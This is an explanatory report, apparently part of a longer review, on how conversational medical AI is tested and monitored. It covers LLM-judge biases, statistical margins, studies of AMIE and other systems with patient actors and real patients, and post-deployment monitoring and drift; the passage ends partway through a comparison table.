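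Fajardo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well MedPI's judges agree with medical experts across the 105 dimensions. Even with perfect judges, comparing two equally good models on all 105 at the usual 5% significance threshold would produce about five false differences. Individual scores are therefore best used to decide what to investigate. A developer who sees a low score for medication safety can read the published transcripts to find out whether the model missed something.

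### Judges that favour their own answers

An LLM judge may rank its own answer first because it is biased or because that answer is the best. To tell these apart, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer the 620 questions from OpenEvidence's users. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave it.

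All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 0.97. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding names offers little protection. Ansari and colleagues suspect that judges respond to a familiar style. OpenAI's two models had the largest biases, and the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that OpenAI's models were the most common judges in medical AI research.

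The researchers also tested the eight models on 200 MedSP1000 scenarios, where the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. Rankings changed a great deal with the length of the conversation. The larger Qwen model came first when judges saw two turns and last when they saw eight.

The judges also preferred longer answers. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on the written questions and up to 3 places higher in the conversations. Longer answers may have contained more useful information, but the researchers had not finished a physician review that could help show whether they did.

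Pombal and colleagues found a similar bias in yes-or-no marking. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more, out of 100, than a panel of five judges did, after allowing for how strict it was in general. The Llama models did not clearly favour themselves. The panel's judges were also LLMs, so the comparison can't prove whether GPT-5 or the panel was right. The programming tests are more conclusive, because running the code shows whether it works. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge on those tests, but was about 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty code as faulty code from unrelated models.

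Using LLM judges from several companies reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and the panel may still disagree with doctors. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made LLM judges agree more with one another but didn't make them agree more with people.

### Physicians disagree too

In the HealthBench data, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the verdicts that at least two of them had marked. Very little of this was because some physicians marked more strictly than others. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case or on chance.

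Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed on 28.0% of verdicts when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when the medical question had no settled answer and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Test designers can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by writing fuller cases, although missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician marked the same item twice, so the study could not measure how often physicians would have changed their own verdicts.

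Graders' scores can also agree closely just because most of them fall in a narrow range. In *DischargeBench* (2026), physicians and an LLM judge usually gave similar scores because they rated most conversations 4 or 5, but they did not reliably agree on which conversations were better. This level of agreement is enough for a test that only needs to catch very bad conversations, but not for one that ranks good models.

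The most favourable result comes from *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, where the judge and trained annotators agreed on 95.37% of 3,864 rubric items. All the items came from one model's answers, so the result may not hold for other models. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a judge the researchers developed for the task agreed with physicians more closely than the general-purpose GPT-5.1 did, with macro F1 scores of 0.826 and 0.759 respectively.

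### Wording, order and random variation

In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge's verdicts change when the text stays the same. They tested six open models on German hospital documents that experts had already rated. The documents were summaries, discharge letters and letters to patients, so the exact figures may not apply to consultations.

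More detailed instructions did not reliably help. Adding written rules for each criterion moved all six judges' ratings further from the experts'. Adding worked examples brought three judges closer, but the effect varied by task. When the judges had to find errors, examples raised the share of errors that one judge caught by 16.7 percentage points and lowered another's by 14.8. When the researchers asked which of two discharge summaries was better and then swapped their order, the judges changed their answer in 17% to 34% of cases.

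The team also ran each judge with three random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. In error detection, verdicts on the same text differed between runs about 6.5% to 10.3% of the time. At a rate of 8% per item, marking the invented eight-item rubric a second time would change at least one verdict in about half the conversations. Much of this variation would average out over hundreds of cases, but a hospital should be wary of a verdict on one conversation from a single run. One of the most consistent judges on rating scales was the least consistent at finding errors, so testers need to measure repeatability on the task they intend to use.

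A judge's scores can be repeatable and still be wrong. Pakull and colleagues chose one judge for its closeness to the experts, yet on the rating scales its ratings differed from the experts' 57.2% of the time, and it consistently rated texts as more accurate than the experts did. Another judge, chosen for error detection, missed 10% of the major or critical errors.

### How many cases and how many repeats?

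Even with a perfect judge, a score depends on which cases happen to be in the test. If a model gets a proportion p of n cases right, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

GPT-4 scored 52% on 215 cases in AgentClinic, so the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 215), or about 3.4 percentage points. If two models with about that accuracy take separate sets of 215 cases, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 3.4 × √2, or about 4.8 points. Their scores must differ by more than about 9 points (1.96 × 4.8) to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A 3-point difference would be significant only with about 2,100 cases per model.

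Giving both models the same cases usually makes the comparison more precise, because only the cases on which they differ matter. Suppose only the first model is right on 30 of the 215 cases, and only the second is right on 15. The difference in accuracy is just 7 points, but chance would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

Adding rubric items narrows a score's margin of error much less than adding cases does. If MedSP1000's 24,602 items were independent, the margin around GPT-5.5's score would be about 0.6 points. But items from the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, so Liang and colleagues calculated the margin from whole cases and got about 1.8 points.

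Repeated runs show whether a system that handled a case well once would do so again. If a system has the same 90% chance of success on every case, and its attempts are independent, it will succeed on all eight of eight attempts only 43% of the time (0.9^8). A system that always succeeds on nine cases in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same average, but it will succeed on all eight attempts for 90% of cases. Its failures are also easier to find and guard against.

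On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks on an average attempt and 28.0% on all three attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 10% on all three, so its successes must have been concentrated on certain tasks. Even eight repeats are too few to establish that a system is safe, because a system that fails 31% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding on all eight.

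Few of the interview tests measure this variation. Liang and colleagues had models choose the most likely word each time, which makes results easier to reproduce but can hide variation that patients would encounter. MedPI has up to three conversations for each patient and model, but Fajardo and colleagues did not study how its scores change with different seeds, prompts or judges.

### What a test report should disclose

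*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* recommends reporting how well judges agree with experts and how much the prompt affects them. Ansari and colleagues want results for each judge separately, and Pakull and colleagues suggest storing the model version, prompt, seed and time with every automated verdict. Together with the calculations above, this suggests that a report should include:

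- the exact versions of the tested model, simulated patient and judge, their prompts and settings, and whether any of them come from the same company
- the rubric, its weights and the formula for the score, with dangerous errors listed separately
- the judge's agreement with physicians on each criterion, next to the physicians' agreement with one another
- the scores from a judge made by another company and from a reworded prompt
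- the number of cases and of runs per case, with a margin of error calculated from whole cases
- the average success rate and the share of cases in which the system succeeded every time.

Most of this costs little, because the testers already have the information or can get it by rerunning the software. The physicians' marks are the main expense. A tester with a small budget could have two physicians independently mark a random sample of conversations, plus every conversation in which the judge reported a dangerous error. The random sample is needed to find dangerous errors that the judge missed.

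## How have AI systems done with patient actors and with real patients?

Google has tested AMIE, its research system for diagnostic conversation, with trained actors playing the patients and specialist physicians grading the results. In most interview tests, software fills both roles. Studies with people are slow and expensive, but they avoid the main doubts about simulated patients and LLM judges. AMIE and a few other systems have since been tried with real patients, which gives some evidence on whether success with actors carries over.

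### Three studies with patient actors

The studies adapt the OSCE to text chat. An actor plays the same scripted case twice, once typing to AMIE and once to a primary care physician, so that neither gets easier cases. The order is random, and the actor doesn't know which is which. After each consultation, AMIE or the physician fills in a form with possible diagnoses and a plan. Specialists then rate the transcripts and forms without knowing who produced them, and the actors rate the consultations.

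*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) reports the first study, which used 159 scenarios and 20 physicians. Saab and colleagues (2026) let the actors share images and documents, and tested a version of AMIE described in Google Research's *AMIE gains vision*. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested how AMIE and 21 physicians from India and Canada managed treatment over time. It used 100 scenarios of three visits each, usually about two days apart. At each new visit, the script changed the symptoms and supplied test results or the response to treatment. AMIE and the physicians could both consult 627 British guidance documents.

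| Study | Model AMIE ran on | Measure | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | PaLM 2 | First diagnosis correct | 78% | 66% |
| Saab and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Correct diagnosis in top three | 80% | 68% |
| Liévin and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | First-visit plan appropriate | 95% | 72% |

The actors also liked talking to AMIE. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), an earlier version of the first study, actors rated AMIE significantly higher than they rated the physicians on 24 of 26 measures, and specialists did the same on 28 of 32.

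AMIE's lead over physicians on first-visit treatment plans grew between the preprint and the published paper. The preprint, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), reported that 88% of AMIE's plans were appropriate, against 74% of the physicians', with a single specialist rating each case. After a referee asked about this, the team collected three ratings per case and used the middle one, which widened the gap from 14 percentage points to 23. Using the middle of three ratings tends to raise a share that is already high, but it should have raised the physicians' share too, and theirs fell slightly, so the first-visit lead is fairly well supported. The first visit is also the most favourable one to quote, because in the preprint the difference in overall appropriateness was not significant at the second or third visit.

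### What the actors could not test

The physicians AMIE outperformed were working in an unfamiliar way. Most doctors do not normally diagnose strangers by typing, while LLMs are trained to produce text. The physicians could not hear a patient's voice, watch someone walk or press on a painful abdomen to check for appendicitis, so they had to rely on asking questions.

The scripts also favour a system that follows written guidance. Liévin and colleagues based each scenario on a known diagnosis and two British guidance documents, and some of the ratings measured how closely a plan followed those documents. A journal referee asked whether physicians from India and Canada would have scored better if judged against their local guidelines. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* adds that doctors aren't strictly bound by guidelines. It raises similar doubts about the simulated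 cases used to test MIRA, an AI agent for hospital records described in a study that Nature published at the same time.

The quality of the human baseline is harder to judge. One referee, a physician, read two sample cases, according to Nature's *Peer Review File*. In one, the study's doctor had concluded that the patient had rheumatoid arthritis without asking further questions, which the referee thought untypical of real practice. Two cases can't show that the other 98 were poor. The researchers later agreed to release all 120 scenarios, including the 20 used for development. Others can now check how realistic the cases are, although future models may also be trained on them.

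### How soon the result went out of date

For AMIE, Liévin and colleagues gave the general model Gemini 1.5 Flash extra medical training and added software that directs it through each task. One part of the software handles the conversation with the patient, planning, drafting and revising each reply. Another searches clinical guidance, writes four draft treatment plans and merges them. The Decoder reported that the advantage of this set-up "almost vanished" when the researchers moved it to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

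The paper's supplement supports this. At a referee's request, Liévin and colleagues recreated the whole study in software, with a simulated patient and an LLM judge, and ran the 100 scenarios on different versions of the system. The table shows the share of visits that the judge rated favourably. The averages weight the supplement's 25 criteria equally.

| System | Average over 25 criteria | Plan appropriate |
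|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash alone | 83% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash with AMIE's harness | 89% | 79.0% |
| AMIE as tested with actors (harness and extra training) | 87% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 97% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with AMIE's harness | 98% | 93.7% |

The harness added about six points to the older model's score and one to the newer model's. Some benefits remained with the newer model, such as a rise from 91.3% to 96.3% for monitoring and adjusting the plan. But the newer model without any additions did much better than the version of AMIE that the actors had consulted. Even on the older model, the extra training improved history-taking but made treatment plans worse.

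These scores warrant some caution because Gemini 2.5 Flash also simulated the patient and acted as the judge, and LLM judges tend to favour their own answers. The newer model also had little room to improve.

Scoring a test with fixed answers doesn't depend on a judge. Liévin and colleagues built RxQA, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, half of them from American drug labels. On the American half, without access to the labels, AMIE scored 59.0% and plain Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 48.1%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, AMIE scored 74.0% and the plain model 73.1%. The first gap is probably inflated, because the researchers kept only questions that plain Gemini 1.5 Flash got wrong without the label. The comparison on the newer model doesn't have this problem, and the similar scores suggest that AMIE's additions had become almost unnecessary for this task.

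How long a test result stays valid therefore depends on the claim. The finding that an AI can match physicians in scripted text consultations probably still holds, since newer models are generally stronger. But the finding that this requires a specialised system was out of date before the paper appeared in June 2026, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had come out after the experiment. A hospital that relied on such a study could pay extra for a specialised product that does what a newer general model can do unaided. It would need to compare the two again whenever either changed, ideally on the same cases.

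### Real cases without a conversation

The emergency department study by Peter Brodeur and colleagues, published in Science, is closer to practice because its 76 cases were real. At triage, the model was right or nearly right in nine more cases than the better of two physicians.

The cases included the kind of vague and incomplete notes that a script writer might tidy up, so the result addresses one objection to the actor studies. But the model only read what staff had already written, and nobody acted on its answer, so the study can't show whether using the model would improve what happens to patients next.

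### Mo, an assistant under supervision

*Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes an early randomised study of an LLM talking to real patients, run in France in autumn 2024. Alan, a health insurer, already had a chat service where members could ask a doctor questions. The researchers added an assistant called Mo, built from several companies' models.

Over three weeks, the researchers randomly offered Mo in 474 of 926 suitable conversations and left the other 452 to doctors alone. The software had already excluded 640 others, including those about insurance and those with signs of mental distress. Of the patients offered Mo, 340 accepted and 298 finished the conversation. A doctor had to review each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes, could take over at any time, and always spoke to the patient at the end.

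Patients offered Mo rated the service 4.58 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.42 for the control group, who were not offered Mo. The Mo group also found the information slightly clearer, but ratings for trust and empathy were about the same in both groups. These differences are small, and only 17% of the Mo group and 24% of the control group gave ratings. All the patients had heard from a doctor by the end, so the scores partly reflect the doctor's contribution.

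The supervising doctors rated 95% of the completed conversations good or excellent. Of Mo's 1,265 messages, they rated 45 poor and hid three from patients, and no harm resulted. They judged no conversation dangerous overall, although one contained a potentially dangerous inaccuracy. With no dangerous conversations among 298, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would matter in a service that handled over 58,000 conversations in nine months. The doctors worked for the service and knew they were rating an AI, and Alan funded the study. Lizée and colleagues did not measure whether patients got better.

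Mo ran on models from 2024, so its error rate is weak evidence about current systems. Its form of supervision is still of interest because patients could read messages before a doctor had checked them. This keeps the conversation quick but leaves up to 15 minutes in which a patient could act on bad advice.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google tested AMIE with real patients in 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) recruited people with urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit. AMIE took a history and suggested diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

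The supervision was much stricter than Mo's. A physician watched every conversation live on a shared screen and could stop it if the patient was at risk, became very distressed or asked to end it. Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished, and nobody had to stop a conversation for safety reasons.

Zero stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. The supervisors also stepped in three times without stopping AMIE. In one case, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and in the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's mistake about the date of an operation. These events were minor, but the first two involved the kind of advice an unsupervised system would have to get right.

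The study also left out many of the patients likely to be hardest for AMIE. Clinic staff had already removed anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Everyone had to speak English and use a computer rather than a phone. None of the participants needed to go to an emergency department, so the study couldn't test whether AMIE would have sent a patient who did.

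Eight weeks later, physicians reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and decided on a final diagnosis for each. That diagnosis was first on AMIE's list for 56% of patients, in the top three for 75% and somewhere on the list for 90%. The final diagnoses were not entirely independent of AMIE, because in the 52 cases without a confirming test they often rested on the judgment of a doctor who may have read AMIE's suggestions. The 46 cases with a confirming test are a better check. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's accuracy was still high in these cases, though somewhat lower than in the other 52.

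Evaluators rated AMIE's diagnoses and plans alongside those of the patients' own clinicians, without knowing the source of each. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in whether the plans were appropriate and safe, but they rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient, read the full record and see AMIE's conversation, while AMIE had only what the patient typed.

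The clinicians completed 60 surveys, and in 16 they said they had not had time to read AMIE's material. In 75% of the other 44, they found the material helpful, and in 57% they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. They called it somewhat harmful once. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether these changes led to better care.

### Decision support in Kenya and elsewhere

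An AI can also advise the clinician instead of talking to the patient. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports the largest early study of this kind, at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. The study tested AI Consult, a tool that OpenAI helped to develop. It runs inside the clinic's record system and reads the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one, and the clinician decides what to do.

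The study covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others did not. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. These are relative reductions, so if clinicians without the tool had made treatment errors in 50 of every 100 visits, those with it would have made them in about 43 or 44 of every 100.

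Korom and colleagues found no case in which AI Consult's advice had caused harm, and no significant difference in how many patients later said they were not feeling better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, and a study needs a very large number of patients to detect a small improvement, so the avoided errors may still have been important. But reviewers can find errors only in what the clinician wrote down, and an AI that prompts fuller notes could make care look better than it is. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that AI Consult improved documented decisions, but much weaker that it improved patients' health.

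Other evidence on real care is patchier. Brodeur and colleagues cite a trial in which patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist, which made the consultations more efficient and made care seem better coordinated. They also cite a comparison of an AI's recommendations with doctors' final decisions in virtual urgent care, but it was retrospective, and the AI combined older machine learning methods with fixed rules. In an experiment mentioned in the supplement to the AMIE treatment study, general cardiologists used AMIE on complex cases, and their plans improved in 64% of cases and got worse in 3%. This is encouraging for decision support, but the cardiologists were working on assigned cases rather than in a clinic.

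### Did success with actors carry over?

AMIE is the only one of these systems with published results from both actors and a clinic, which can be compared roughly:

| | With actors | In the Boston clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | More accurate than physicians | No significant difference in quality |
| Treatment plans | As good as physicians' or better | Equally appropriate and safe, but less practical and cost-effective |
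| Physicians' ratings of AMIE's conversation | Favourable | Higher still |
| Patients' ratings of AMIE's conversation | Higher than for physicians | Mostly favourable, but lower than the actors' ratings |

AMIE took good histories from real patients and suggested sensible diagnoses, as the actor studies had led people to expect, but those studies were not a good guide to how it would compare with doctors. The most likely reason is that doctors in the clinic could examine patients and read their records, which they couldn't do in the actor studies. If a system outperforms physicians in text chat, a hospital should therefore take that as a sign that the system is worth trying in a clinic, but shouldn't expect it to outperform the hospital's own doctors there.

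Patients also trusted AMIE less than the results with actors had suggested. Fewer than half felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Better acting is unlikely to fix this, because an actor describing an invented illness has no private information at stake.

One system is too few to establish how well actor scores predict clinical results, and AMIE changed between studies. The Boston version ran on Gemini 2.5 without special medical training, whereas the versions in the first and third actor studies had an older model and extra training. Halfway through the clinic study, the researchers also switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but their main results combine the two models. A proper test of prediction would rank several systems with actors,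 keep each system unchanged, and check whether the ranking held with real patients.

In the Boston, France and Kenya studies, a clinician was responsible for every patient. The studies therefore also avoided the problem seen in the Oxford trial, where people used a chatbot alone and often failed to act on good advice, but they do not show what would happen without a clinician.

### Are the interactive tests running out of room?

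Some interactive tests already have the ceiling problem that made MedQA less useful. In the software version of the treatment study, Gemini 2.5 Flash without any additions scored at least 95% on 20 of the 25 criteria. The researchers had already dropped two other criteria, empathy and clear explanation, because the judge rated nearly every case favourably. Human ratings have a similar problem. In ratings by three specialists per case, 95% of AMIE's first-visit plans were appropriate, so a better system could gain only five percentage points. In the preprint, Palepu and colleagues found no preference between AMIE and the physicians in about half of the comparisons on aspects of treatment reasoning.

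This is due more to the scoring than to the interview format. The software version counted a rating of "fair" as favourable on some criteria and a neutral rating as favourable on others, so an adequate consultation could get full marks. Even GPT-5.5 still scores well below the maximum on tests that check specific actions, such as MedSP1000 and PhysicianBench. Designers of actor studies could get a wider spread of scores by having specialists mark each important question and action separately. They could also add cases that AMIE's clinic study had to exclude, such as a patient who needs an ambulance but doesn't want one.

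## How is a clinical AI monitored and updated once it is in use?

In the Boston study, a physician watched every conversation live, and Mo's doctors had to review each message within 15 minutes. Few clinics could sustain this level of review for years, but a system that works well in its first month can get worse later. A hospital therefore needs a less labor-intensive way to detect when its AI is making more mistakes, and a plan for responding.

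Plans for monitoring clinical AI after deployment are rare. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which only 9% had such a plan. Evidence from before deployment is often limited too. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Most AI devices on the American market analyze scans or other measurements rather than hold conversations, so these figures are only a rough guide to how hospitals handle LLMs.

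### Setting up the monitoring

Suppose a clinic introduces an assistant that interviews patients by text before their appointments, then sends the doctor a summary and a list of possible diagnoses. The clinic first needs a log of each conversation that includes the patient's messages, the assistant's replies, the exact version of the model, the instructions it was given, any documents it looked up, and what the doctor did afterwards. If staff later find ten bad summaries, they can check the log to see whether all ten came from the same version.

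A log covers only the use the clinic knows about. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) warns that staff may develop their own prompts for private use and never report them. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) cites a survey of 1,000 UK doctors in which 20% said they used generative AI tools in their practice.

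Before anyone relies on the system, the clinic can run it silently, which is also called shadow deployment. The AI receives real cases as they arrive, but nobody treating the patients sees its output. Researchers then compare its output with the doctors' decisions. This can expose practical problems that tidy test cases miss. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that had matched specialists on past images but failed in clinics in Thailand. Poor lighting and slow internet caused it to reject images or time out, which disrupted the nurses' work. A silent run in the same clinics would probably have revealed the rejected images, but not how nurses would cope with them.

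Silent running works better for an AI that reads notes, such as Penda Health's AI Consult, than for one that interviews patients. An interviewing AI could silently read a nurse's conversation with a patient and propose its own next question, but it would never get an answer. For this kind of AI, the closest substitute is a supervised start like the one in Boston.

Once the assistant is in regular use, clinicians review a sample of its conversations. Part of the sample should be random, to show how often mistakes happen. The rest can come from conversations that patients, staff or software have flagged, because reviewers find more mistakes per hour in these. According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough by themselves. A patient who receives plausible but wrong advice may not know there is anything to complain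 about.

An LLM judge could read every conversation, but it would need monitoring too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* suggests running the judge silently before relying on it and re-validating it periodically, since it may keep applying criteria that doctors have abandoned. The clinic should also avoid updating the judge and the assistant in the same week, because if the scores then changed, nobody could tell which update was responsible.

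Finally, the clinic links conversations to outcomes, such as the final diagnosis, a return visit or an emergency admission. This takes time. The Boston researchers waited eight weeks, and even then only 46 of the 98 patients had a test that confirmed the diagnosis. The clinic never learns some outcomes because the patient recovers at home or goes to a different hospital, which may not share its data. The missing outcomes may include some of the worst. A patient whom the assistant wrongly reassured could end up in another hospital's emergency department, and the clinic's records would show only that the patient didn't come back.

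### When should an alarm go off?

The number of poor conversations varies by chance from week to week, so the clinic has to decide how large an increase should trigger an investigation. Suppose reviewers normally rate 4% of conversations poor, close to the share of Mo's messages that its doctors rated poor. If they review 200 random conversations a week, they should find about eight poor ones. The table compares two possible alarm thresholds.

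| Alarm threshold | False alarms if nothing has changed | Chance of an alarm in a given week if the rate doubles to 8% | Chance if the rate rises to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or more poor conversations | About one every 32 weeks | 74% | 13% |
| 16 or more poor conversations | About one every 143 weeks | 54% | 4% |

The lower threshold is the better choice here because it catches a doubling of the error rate sooner and causes only one unnecessary investigation every seven or eight months. But neither threshold is good at detecting a rise from 4% to 5%, which would mean an extra 1,000 poor conversations in every 100,000. To detect smaller changes, the clinic could review more conversations or combine the results from several weeks.

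An alarm is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it. Marcus Schabacker, head of the American healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that hospitals should decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) distinguishes three decisions: overriding the AI for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and declaring it safe to restart. A nurse might need to override the AI in seconds, while the decision to restart it could wait for a committee.

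A clinical AI becomes harder to suspend the longer staff have relied on it. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* points out that LLMs can erode healthcare workers' skills, which makes it difficult to take a failing model offline. A hospital could prepare by holding occasional sessions without the AI, much as it rehearses for a computer failure.

Returning to an earlier version is less disruptive than switching the AI off, but it works only if the new version caused the problem and the old one is still available. A hospital that rents a model over the internet may find that the supplier has withdrawn the old version, so it should ask whether old versions will remain available before signing the contract.

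### Harm too rare to appear in a sample

Suppose clinicians review 1,000 random conversations and find no severe harm. If severe harm occurs at a rate p, and each conversation is independent of the others, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^1000. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

Even if a review finds no severe cases, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.3%, or 300 severe cases in 100,000 conversations. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations reviewed.

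| Conversations reviewed without finding severe harm | Upper limit on the rate | Cases per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. But showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 reviews. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours of work, or roughly three years for one full-time clinician.

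The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every severe harm. They will probably miss some, because a transcript can look fine when the patient left out a crucial symptom. If they catch only half, the limit for 1,000 conversations doubles to 0.6%.

Flagging helps find individual cases but does much less to lower the limit. Suppose software flags 2,000 of a service's 100,000 conversations, and clinicians review every flagged one. They may find several patients who need urgent help, but they still have to rely on the random sample to learn about the other 98,000. If 1,000 conversations sampled from that group show no severe cases, the group could still include up to about 290 that the software missed.

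Updates make the problem worse because, strictly speaking, reviews of an old version are not evidence about its replacement. If the supplier changes the model every month and the clinic reviews 1,000 conversations a month, the clinic cannot show that any one version has a severe harm rate below about 0.3%. It could pool reviews from different versions if it had good reason to think that the updates didn't affect safety, and one purpose of testing updates before release is to provide that reason.

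Hospitals can also share reports of AI errors. In August 2026, ECRI extended its network for reporting medical device problems to include AI errors, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Mariah Taylor, 2026). Such a network may reveal a type of harm too rare for any single hospital to see more than once. But it can't show how often errors occur, because it doesn't count the conversations that went well or the errors that nobody reported.

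### When the AI changes the evidence

Staff act on an AI's output, and their actions change the data used to judge it. Suppose an AI warns that 100 hospital patients will each need intensive care within a day, and 40 of them would have needed it if nobody had acted. Doctors respond to the warnings and prevent 25 of those cases. The records then show that only 15 of the 100 patients went to intensive care, so the AI appears to have raised 85 false alarms when it raised 60.

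The AI looks worse because its warnings helped. If its developer retrained it on these records, it could learn that such patients are at low risk and stop warning about them. Nobody can act on the warnings during a silent run, so it avoids this problem and gives the hospital a baseline for later comparison. After that, the log should record how staff respond to each warning. The hospital could also withhold some warnings at random, but this would be ethical only while doctors were unsure whether the warnings helped.

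The effect can also make a wrong suggestion look right. If an assistant wrongly suggests migraine and a busy doctor accepts it, the record will list migraine. The Boston study ran some risk of this in the cases without a confirming test. If a clinic measured only how often doctors agreed with its AI, the figure could rise simply because doctors had become less careful.

According to Schabacker, a hospital can require a clinician to look at every X-ray that an AI has interpreted, but it can't tell from a brief glance how often reviewers catch serious errors. The hospital could find out by having other clinicians diagnose a random sample of patients without seeing the AI's output, then comparing their answers with the record.

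### Finding the cause of drift

When performance changes, the cause may be the AI or the world around it. A tester can often tell which by running a fixed set of saved cases through the system at regular intervals.

| What changed | Example | Score on the saved cases |
|---|---|---|
| The patients | An outbreak of flu brings in many more people with coughs | Stays the same |
| Medical practice | New guidance replaces a standard drug | Stays the same until someone updates the correct answers |
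| The incoming data | A laboratory starts reporting results in different units | Stays the same |
| The users | Doctors start pasting in whole notes instead of short questions | Stays the same |
| The model | The supplier installs a new version | May change |
| The surrounding software | A new search tool retrieves different documents | May change |

If the model still does well on the saved cases but real conversations get worse, the clinic should look for a change in its patients, data or staff. If the score on the saved cases falls by more than the usual variation between runs, the model or its software has probably changed. The clinic should update the saved cases as medicine changes and keep them private.

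Supplier changes are hard to avoid with LLMs because many clinical products run on another company's general model. When systems changed partway through testing in NOHARM and the Boston study, the researchers knew, but a hospital might not. The hospital could ask its supplier for advance notice and for a version that stays fixed until it agrees to a change.

Rosenthal and colleagues argue that it isn't necessary to separate the causes, because the model, its users and the surrounding software should be judged on how well they perform together, and a gradual decline is a clear sign of trouble whatever its source. They are right about when to raise an alarm, but fixing the problem requires knowing the cause, since retraining the model would be a poor response if a laboratory had changed its units.

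### Freeze each version or let the system learn?

Developers usually train a clinical AI model, test it and lock its weights before it is used with patients. They could update it later if monitoring revealed a problem, but Rosenthal and colleagues say there are few examples of this. They call this approach the linear model and propose an alternative, dynamic deployment, in which the system can keep learning and changing while researchers study it in a clinical trial.

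In dynamic deployment, a clinical AI system keeps changing after its initial training. While in use, it receives feedback such as readmission rates, the time doctors spend on each note, expert reviews and patient surveys. Developers or automated tools respond by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions, adding safeguards, changing the screen that doctors see or teaching staff to write better prompts. A trial of this approach evaluates the whole system, including its users and the method of updating, and can include a control group that receives ordinary care.

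Rosenthal and colleagues cite adaptive drug trials, which researchers have used for more than 30 years, as a precedent for dynamic deployment. In these trials, a statistical model learns from each patient's result and adjusts how it assigns the next patients to treatments. The precedent is imperfect because these trials change who receives a drug or how much they get, but not the drug itself, whereas dynamic deployment also changes the AI being tested. If an AI made 5% fewer errors than doctors over a year, that average could combine results from a good version in the spring and a bad one in the autumn.

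The two approaches also differ in how they would handle an update:

| | Freezing each version | Dynamic deployment |
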